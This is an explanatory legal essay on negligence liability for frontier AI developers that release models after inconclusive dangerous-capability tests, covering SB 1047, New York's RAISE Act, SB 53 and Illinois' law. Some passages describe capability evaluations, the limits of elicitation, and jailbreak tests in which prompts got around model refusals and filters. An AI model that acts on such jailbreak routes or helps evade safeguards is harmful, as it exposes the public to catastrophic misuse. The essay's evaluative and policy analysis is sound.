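# Negligence liability for releasing frontier AI models whose catastrophic risks were not ruled out

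## What negligence law requires, and what it means for a risk not to be ruled out

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay compensation when their failure to take reasonable care injures someone else. It applies by default to almost any risky activity, including new ones that no legislature has addressed. Legal scholars now ask how it applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, these companies test it for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and some of the tests are inconclusive. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts have decided few if any cases about the makers of such models. The legal position of a developer who releases a model despite inconclusive tests therefore has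 to be worked out from general principles.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer tests a new model to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The results are inconclusive. The developer says so publicly, adds safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, and releases the model. Fourteen months later, attackers who used the model kill or seriously injure 80 people.

Developers already release models in roughly this way. In November 2026, Anthropic opened its newest model to all users with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a developer would be liable in a similar hypothetical case, where a criminal uses its model to build a destructive computer worm. But their developer neither evaluated the model carefully nor fitted reasonably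 effective safeguards. The developer in the biological case ran the tests, disclosed the doubt and installed protections, which makes the victims' claim much harder.

### The elements of a claim

In the United States, negligence is mostly judge-made state law, and its wording varies by state. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) describes a common core of four or five elements, depending on whether causation counts as one element or two.

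- *Duty.* The defendant must have owed the injured person an obligation to take care. Courts today usually start from a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others, with exceptions, one of which concerns harm that third parties inflict.
- *Breach.* The defendant must have fallen short of reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique.
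- *Factual cause.* The injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct.
- *Scope of liability*, which many courts call proximate cause. The link between the conduct and the injury must not be too remote or too unforeseeable to justify holding the defendant responsible.
- *Harm.* The plaintiff must have suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, typically bodily injury or damage to property.

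The 80 victims can easily establish the element of harm. A business that lost only profits while the authorities dealt with the attack would have more difficulty, because courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. Harm must also occur before anyone can sue for negligence. Choi notes that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. So during the fourteen months between release and attack, nobody has a negligence claim for the later deaths and injuries, however reckless the release may have been.

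The plaintiff has to prove each element of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. If the evidence on any element is evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses. The plaintiff therefore has to show that releasing the model was probably careless, but not that a catastrophe was probable when the developer released it. Even a small chance of a very large harm can make the release careless if the benefits of the release and the burden of further precautions do not justify taking that chance.

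### What a test can show

How careless the release was depends partly on what the developer could have learned from its tests. Developers cannot have someone build a biological weapon as a test, so they measure how much a model can help with parts of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the usual mix of tests. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it contributed. Automated tests covered long virology tasks, questions about laboratory images, and the design of DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. For much of this testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, since a refusal reveals little about what a model can do.

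The results were mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On the DNA problem, the model met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubted that the grading tracked success in a real laboratory, because it could reject workable designs and pass useless ones. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

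A high score on such tests does not establish that a novice could carry out an attack. A low score is only weak evidence that a novice could not, because it depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Someone else may later try prompts or tools that the testers did not, or spend more time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". In one of its biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, below the expert mark of 80%. But the model had declined to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true ability lies somewhere between those figures, so the test does not show whether the model reaches the expert mark.

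Even a perfectly clean set of failures leaves room for danger, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose each attempt to elicit the dangerous behaviour is independent of the others and succeeds with an unknown probability *p*. The chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

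(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that gave dangerous help in 1% of attempts would still pass a 300-trial test about one time in twenty, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts against it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 clean trials.

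That calculation overstates what real tests show. If a developer writes 300 prompts by rewording 30 tasks, and the model tends to fail or succeed on a whole task at once, the result carries about as much information as 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%. The trials also do not represent what attackers will do. Testers have weeks, while the attackers in the invented case had fourteen months to find new ways around the safeguards or combine the model with better tools. The formula bounds only the success rate of the testers' attempts, and applying that bound to anyone else's attempts requires further argument.

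A small number of hard tasks provides even weaker evidence. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's ability to attack computer systems, the model solved 39% of the challenges labelled hard and none in the tier above. If that tier had ten challenges, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26%, even if one could treat the challenges as independent trials of the same thing.

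It is still possible to show that a model lacks a capability, though counting its failures at the final task is a poor way to do it. Better evidence is that the model fails at much easier steps the final task requires, or that it makes mistakes only an expert would catch. Such evidence can support what safety researchers call an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. These arguments get harder to sustain as models improve, because the models stop failing at the easier steps.

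### Shown, not ruled out, ruled out

A developer's tests may therefore show that the danger exists, rule it out, or do neither. Developers' own statements include examples of each.

In early 2025, Anthropic treated one danger as ruled out for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company had set a threshold for models that could give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far below" this threshold to be released under ordinary safeguards.

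When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", its name for a stricter set of safeguards and security measures. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic said that it did not yet know whether the model needed the stricter protections, and that it was applying them as a precaution while it continued testing. People sometimes misread the statement as an admission that the model was dangerous.

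By 2026 this middle position had become familiar. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for helping people with basic training to produce known weapons, and that it had conservatively treated earlier, less capable models as if they did. The summary at the front of the same document says more firmly that Anthropic judges the model to have the capability. Lawyers for the victims of an attack would quote the summary, and the developer's lawyers would quote the later passage, but how much either passage would matter in court depends on the law of foreseeability. OpenAI took a similar position on GPT-6 Astra. The model reached OpenAI's pass mark on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as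 High", meaning that it could give meaningful help to a novice, but added that laboratory studies might yet change that conclusion.

A dangerous capability can also go from not ruled out to confirmed within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the top level on its scale of hacking ability. By 1 September, more testing had led the company to conclude in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already shown a milder version of such a capability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company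 network in three of ten runs. A test can prove with one success that a model is capable of something under the test conditions, but it can't prove that the model is incapable of it, however many attempts fail.

The question has taken longer to resolve for biology, where Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on that model's system card, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed it. Without that number, outsiders cannot easily tell whether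 the developer has ruled out a danger or only judged it unlikely.

All these statements concern what a model can do, and a capability is not yet a risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its hacking ability, because it believed that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. When a developer reasons this way, the open question becomes whether the safeguards work, and the same statistics apply to tests of them. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help. The remaining 8.5% is not a failure rate for the whole system, because other filters back up the model's refusals. But testing cannot prove that no jailbreak exists. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective ones against the filters it built for Opus 4, and the company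 fixed the weaknesses they revealed. For liability purposes, a risk is "not ruled out" when testing has shown neither that it exists nor that what remains after safeguards is acceptably small.

### Who has to prove what

Developers' safety policies resolve this kind of doubt against the developer. The policy Anthropic was applying in May 2025 required stricter safeguards both for models that had reached a threshold and for models that the company had "not yet determined" to be far enough below it, so inconclusive tests had the same consequence as bad ones. In February 2026 Anthropic said that for models able to automate AI research to a certain degree, it would also have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks and explaining how it had reduced them. The company rewrote the policy two weeks later and now publishes reports that estimate the risk from all its released models.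 Google DeepMind (2025) likewise includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its assessments. These policies constrain developers less than they appear to, because the developer usually chooses the threshold and judges its own argument. Still, a developer that wants to release a model has to show that the risk is acceptable, and if it fails to, it cannot release the model as it stands.

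Under negligence law, the 80 victims in the invented case, or their families, have to show that the developer was careless. The developer does not have to show that its model was safe, even though most of the evidence is in its files. Inconclusive tests are not enough to prove carelessness, because a careful company can also get inconclusive results. The attack may prove that the model was able to help, but it came fourteen months after release, and the issue is what a reasonable developer would have done with the evidence available at release.

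Victims can argue that the developer was careless to release the model without resolving the doubt about its risks. They would not need to prove that anyone knew the model was dangerous, but they would still have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have tested for longer, added stronger safeguards or held the model back. If the jury finds the evidence on that point evenly balanced, the developer wins. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to protect a model as though it had crossed the threshold if the evidence about its capabilities was evenly balanced.

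## Reasonable care and unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, a California bill with a similar default. Under its first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer's duties depended on whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. Over the next six months legislators replaced that test with "reasonable care", the standard of ordinary negligence. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which banned releases that created an unreasonable risk. Neither rule is in force, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and New York later removed the ban. But legislators drafting them had to decide whether to judge a developer's conduct or the release itself,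 and a court faces much the same choice when a developer releases a model after inconclusive tests.

### From ruling out danger to taking care

The first version of SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to others of similar ability. Before training one, the developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or comparably grave harm, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the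 model to bring it out. A developer that made the determination, in effect an inability argument, was exempt from most of the bill's safety duties.

The developer had to attempt this determination before there was any model to test. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the developer could argue that the planned model would be weaker than one that already had the exemption, or than one that the bill didn't cover and that plainly lacked the dangerous abilities. A company building the most capable model in the world could not argue this, so it had to train the model under safeguards, test it, and then try again to make the determination.

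The developer in the hypothetical biological case could not have made the determination, because its tests were inconclusive. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024), a developer without a determination could still release its model if it put reasonable safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Doubt about the model's abilities therefore added to the developer's duties, but whether it could release the model depended on the size of the remaining risk.

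The first version also dealt with determinations that turned out to be wrong. A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, and a determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if a rival with a comparable model or a recognised testing body had identified it by the time of release. If another company had found that a standard virology test missed a dangerous skill, a developer that kept relying on the test would have lost its protection, even if the other company had not published the finding.

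A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the scheme a catch-22 because, as it read the bill, a developer had to clear a model before training it but could not clear it without training it. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could clear the model, and could train it under safeguards if they could not. The complaint and the pressure to soften the test continued. The California Legislature's amended text of 5 June 2024 replaced "reasonably exclude" with "provide reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent, and added a definition clarifying that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

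Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model that did not yet exist. It also saw little sense in exempting some very large models from a bill premised on very large models being inherently risky. Some supporters of the bill regretted the exemption's removal. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued that it had handled false alarms well, since a developer whose model was behind the safe frontier only had to point that out.

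Until August, another part of the bill still required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener then changed this to a duty to take reasonable care. Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody could foresee every potential harm.

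The change from assurance to care matters a good deal to a developer with inconclusive tests, because care depends on what the developer did rather than on the state of the evidence. A company that cannot tell whether its model would help someone build a weapon will struggle to give assurance that the model is safe, unless it has very good evidence that its safeguards work.

### The final version of SB 1047

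The bill that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing it, the developer had to do four more things:

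- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they led to, back to the model.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to give the state attorney general an annual assessment of the risk that following its own protocol would not be enough.

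The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban extended to the developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by certain cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not, though Calvin thought the definition would still cover a model that pieced together how to make a weapon from obscure virology papers. The bill did not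 define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 80 people dead or seriously injured were enough.

The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" in judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The first version of the bill had listed five similar considerations to guide juries, and it required a new state agency to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a model's hazardous capability had injured. The final version omitted the jury instructions and used the factors as guidance for enforcing the bill's own duties.

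The attorney general would have enforced those duties, and could have asked a court for an injunction, damages, punitive damages and civil penalties. A developer that broke the safety rules could have faced civil penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily injury or loss of property, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

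In the hypothetical case, the 80 deaths and injuries would have met the condition for a penalty if a violation had caused them, whether or not they amounted to mass casualties. The bill would have given the victims no express right to sue, so they would have had to rely on negligence and other existing law, which the bill left intact.

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

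### New York's ban

The RAISE Act passed New York's Senate on 12 June 2025. Its sponsor there, Gounardes (2025), compared using powerful AI without basic safeguards to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt. The text that the legislature passed, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It required them to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests, report safety incidents within 72 hours and implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk. It also barred them from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it did not use the phrase "reasonable care".

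The original RAISE Act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model engaging, without meaningful human intervention, in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person committed it.

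An attack with 80 victims falls short of the first figure, but the ban concerned the risk at the time of release, so the developer could still have violated it. A biological attack that harmed 80 people might have harmed thousands if the attackers had been slightly more skilled or lucky. The attorney general could have argued that the release was unlawful from the first day, fourteen months before the attack.

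That argument would then have had to satisfy the act's rule on causation. Harm inflicted by another person counted as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about, the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

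The second condition fits catastrophic risks poorly. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of an attack that would kill thousands. Many people would call that risk unreasonable, but an attack with a 1% chance is not probable in the ordinary sense. If a court had read "probable" literally, the definition of critical harm would have excluded most of the misuse that the ban seems meant to prevent. The act would then have been harder to enforce than common-law negligence, which does not require the misuse to be probable. A court might instead have read the phrase loosely, to cover what one would expect some users to attempt with such a model.

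Under the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, the same sums that SB 1047's percentages produce for a $100 million model. Unlike SB 1047, the act allowed penalties without actual harm or imminent danger. It gave victims no private right of action but preserved their rights under other law. Developers could still argue that someone else was responsible.

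### Judging the developer or judging the release

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee that abolished the bill's exemption relied on a dictionary definition of "refrain" and concluded that this wording arguably only required developers to try their best not to release such a model. The committee proposed a plain prohibition instead, and the final bill kept a prohibition of this kind.

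SB 1047 therefore had two standards. The duty of reasonable care applied to the developer's conduct, such as testing the model and building safeguards, and the ban to the release. The four factors were only for judging reasonable care, so under the bill's wording even an excellent safety protocol was not a defense to a charge of breaking the ban.

A developer that investigates diligently, finds good reason to think its model harmless, and is wrong has still taken reasonable care. Whether it has complied with the ban depends on how a court measures risk. If the court looks at what the model could actually do, the release created a serious danger that nobody had noticed, and the developer broke the ban despite its care. The release was lawful if the court looks instead at what a careful developer could have known on the day of release, because the risk was small by that measure.

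If a developer runs no tests and its model happens to be harmless, the developer has still failed to take reasonable care, but nobody can sue it for negligence without an injury. SB 1047's civil penalties would probably not have applied either. On the first way of measuring risk, the developer has complied with the ban because the model was never dangerous. On the second, the release was lawful if proper tests would have cleared the model, but it might not have been if they would have been inconclusive.

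| | Duty of reasonable care | Ban, with risk measured by what the model could really do | Ban, with risk measured by what a careful developer could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent developer, dangerous model | Kept | Probably broken | Kept |
| Careless developer, harmless model | Broken | Kept | Broken only if proper tests would have left too much doubt |

Neither legislature said which measure it meant. The California committee's change of wording supports the first, since a prohibition with no reference to effort seems not to excuse a developer for trying hard. But a developer has to decide whether a release is lawful using only the evidence available beforehand. People also normally use the word "risk" for what they cannot be sure of. Someone who fires an unchecked gun at a crowd has taken a terrible risk even if the gun turns out to be empty. The second measure is therefore more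 natural, though a court could have adopted either.

Unlike these two, the hypothetical developer tested its model, knew that the doubt remained, said so and released the model. Even on the second measure, it could have met its duties of care in SB 1047 and still broken the ban. The specific duties covered testing, records and safeguards, and a company can do all of that well and still have a model that poses a serious chance of mass casualties. The ban would then have required the company to withhold the model.

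Ordinary negligence law can reach the same result without a separate ban, because releasing a model can itself be negligent. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act set a numerical limit on how much doubt about a model's safety was acceptable.

### Was the New York ban strict liability?

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, put the RAISE ban under the heading "Strict Liability". Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. The label is partly justified because the state did not have to prove that the developer knew of the danger or had been careless. If a court measured risk by what the model could actually do, a blameless developer could have faced a penalty.

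Even so, the ban was closer to negligence than to strict liability. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage even when the blasting was worth the risk. The RAISE Act banned only unreasonable risks, so a developer that took a reasonable risk had not broken the ban even if a catastrophe followed. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, a court has to weigh benefits and precautions as it would in a negligence case. The causation rule also included foreseeability and reasonable prevention, which strict liability would mostly leave out. Gluck's own comparison describes these conditions as "heightened thresholds for liability", which is hard to reconcile with the heading.

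The original RAISE Act's ban was tougher than negligence law in a different way, because the New York attorney general could have sought a penalty before anyone was hurt. That difference affects when the state can act and has little to do with whether a careful developer is liable.

### What SB 1047 added to negligence law

Supporters of SB 1047 tended to say that its main standard was not new. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers were already liable in tort for failing to take reasonable care, and the bill only clarified this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of existing California law included section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that the final version did not require developers to prove anything or prevent every harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations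 of California's AI safety bill* described the central duty as reasonable care in writing and following a safety protocol.

That describes the standard fairly, but the bill did more than restate it. SB 1047 would have required companies to publish a safety protocol, hire an auditor and keep test records for five years after withdrawing a model, none of which negligence law requires. Those records would have given victims of an attack a far better chance of proving carelessness. The bill would also have let the attorney general sue before anyone was injured, and it would have voided contract terms that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users. *SB 1047 is Amended*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, argues that broad liability waivers were a key part of open-source software's success, and that attacking them even lightly is a radical step.

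Critics also worried about liability before any harm occurred. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained to the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties who later used the model. The August amendments partly addressed this worry by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or created imminent danger. Courts could still issue an injunction without any injury, though Calvin pointed out that California courts do so only to stop wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The California Chamber of Commerce made the more basic objection that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse.

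The other common complaint was vagueness, a concern the Senate committee partly shared. It accepted that reasonableness is a familiar standard in tort law but worried that the word appeared in too many of the bill's definitions. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* similarly argued that New York's attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what an unreasonable risk was. That overstates the discretion, since the attorney general could only bring a case and a judge would have had to agree.

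In a negligence trial, the court knows what happened, who was harmed and usually how. But a court enforcing the original RAISE Act's ban before any attack would have had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and decide whether that chance was acceptable, without earlier cases for comparison.

Weil (2024) argued in a May legal commentary, *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, that the bill, which then still included the exemption, was too weak. He objected that a developer who reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model had no dangerous capabilities would not have violated the bill, however much harm the model later caused. He also doubted the duties on developers without the exemption, arguing that it would be extremely hard to prove their precautions fell short if nobody had yet thought of a better safety method. He wanted developers to pay for the harm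 their systems caused even where nobody could prove that the danger was foreseeable, because they understand the risks best and would then have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had listed.

The bill was slightly stricter than Weil's account of it. A clause excused good-faith mistakes in the decision before training only if the developer reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. This condition did not address dangers that stay hidden until after release, which is the case Weil had in mind. The later amendments did not meet his objection either. A developer that takes reasonable care and still misses a danger has met its duty of care. The ban on unreasonable risk would have applied to that developer only if the courts had measured risk by what the model could actually do.

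## What the enacted disclosure laws leave to tort law

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener wrote a narrower bill. By July 2025, it combined transparency requirements for frontier developers with stronger whistleblower protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It became law that September as SB 53 and took effect in January 2026. New York then rewrote the RAISE Act along the same lines, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. All three disclosure laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but none sets a maximum acceptable risk. A developer can obey all of them and still release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. If someone builds and uses one, the victims have to seek compensation through tort law.

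### What developers have to do

The three laws share most of their wording. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

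SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before a release. The company decides its own approach to each topic and can change it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

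Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. For a developer under the revenue threshold, the report covers only basic matters such as intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

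The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than California's law. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas California only requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they deploy a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office can ask for more.

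Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties and describes any material departures, and the developer publishes the report with redactions. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audit checks companies against their own standards. The same article says New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation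 in which the industry had heavy influence.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
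| Right for victims to sue under the act | Not mentioned | Act creates none | Act creates none |
| Preserves rights under other law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding about "due care" | Yes | Yes | No |

In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard because developers offer their models in all three states. The laws' reliance on disclosure was deliberate. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, has state bodies check their claims, and aims to produce evidence for later policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), AEI's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

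### The laws applied to the hypothetical attack

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case is large and releases its model in February 2027, which puts the attack in April 2028. At release, the California and New York laws apply in full, while Illinois requires a report on the model but not yet a framework.

Releasing the model despite inconclusive tests breaks none of these laws. The developer published its results and admitted they were inconclusive, so it has probably also met its duties to report on the model and not to mislead the public. If it had announced that the tests proved the model safe, it would have violated all three laws, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

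Whether the developer followed its framework depends on what it had promised there. If it promised stricter safeguards whenever tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, and it installed them, it complied. If it promised a second round of tests and skipped them to meet a launch date, California and New York could each seek a penalty. Another developer whose framework never mentioned a second round could skip it without facing that penalty.

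After the attack, the developer must report a critical safety incident, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines start when the developer discovers the relevant facts or has reason to believe them, and it may not learn that the attackers used its model until investigators tell it.

The attack must also meet the definition of a catastrophic risk that has materialised. With 80 people dead or seriously injured, it passes the threshold of more than 50. But the model must have provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon, and information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The harm must come from a single incident. If the attackers had struck two cities months apart and injured 40 people in each, the developer could have argued that neither attack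 qualified.

### The gaps, and how far negligence fills them

None of the three laws limits the risk that a developer may take when it releases a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, because the act makes companies disclose information without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. New York's law originally included a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but the amendments repealed the whole article that contained it, and the replacement has nothing similar.

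Negligence law has a standard for the release itself, and a developer can fall short of it even after filing every required document on time. But courts can apply that standard only after an injury.

The disclosure laws also do not compensate victims. The states collect the penalties, and Illinois pays those it collects into a fund run by its attorney general. Negligence law is meant to compensate victims, and in principle it can do so in full here, provided that they can prove their case and the developer can pay.

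The penalties are small. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. New York's original act allowed ten times as much for each violation. A developer might commit several violations at once, but the laws do not specify how to count them. The laws also do not cap negligence damages. If a court awarded an average of $5 million for each of the 80 victims, the developer would owe $400 million. That gives a company a much stronger reason to be careful than the penalties do, although the company will discount the figure by the chance that victims lose in court or never connect the attack to its model.

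Some developers and some harms fall outside the laws. A company that trains a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under them, however dangerous the model is. A company above that line with revenue of $400 million has to publish a basic report, disclose incidents and avoid misleading statements. But it does not need a framework, and the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier models would burden relatively harmless ones. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

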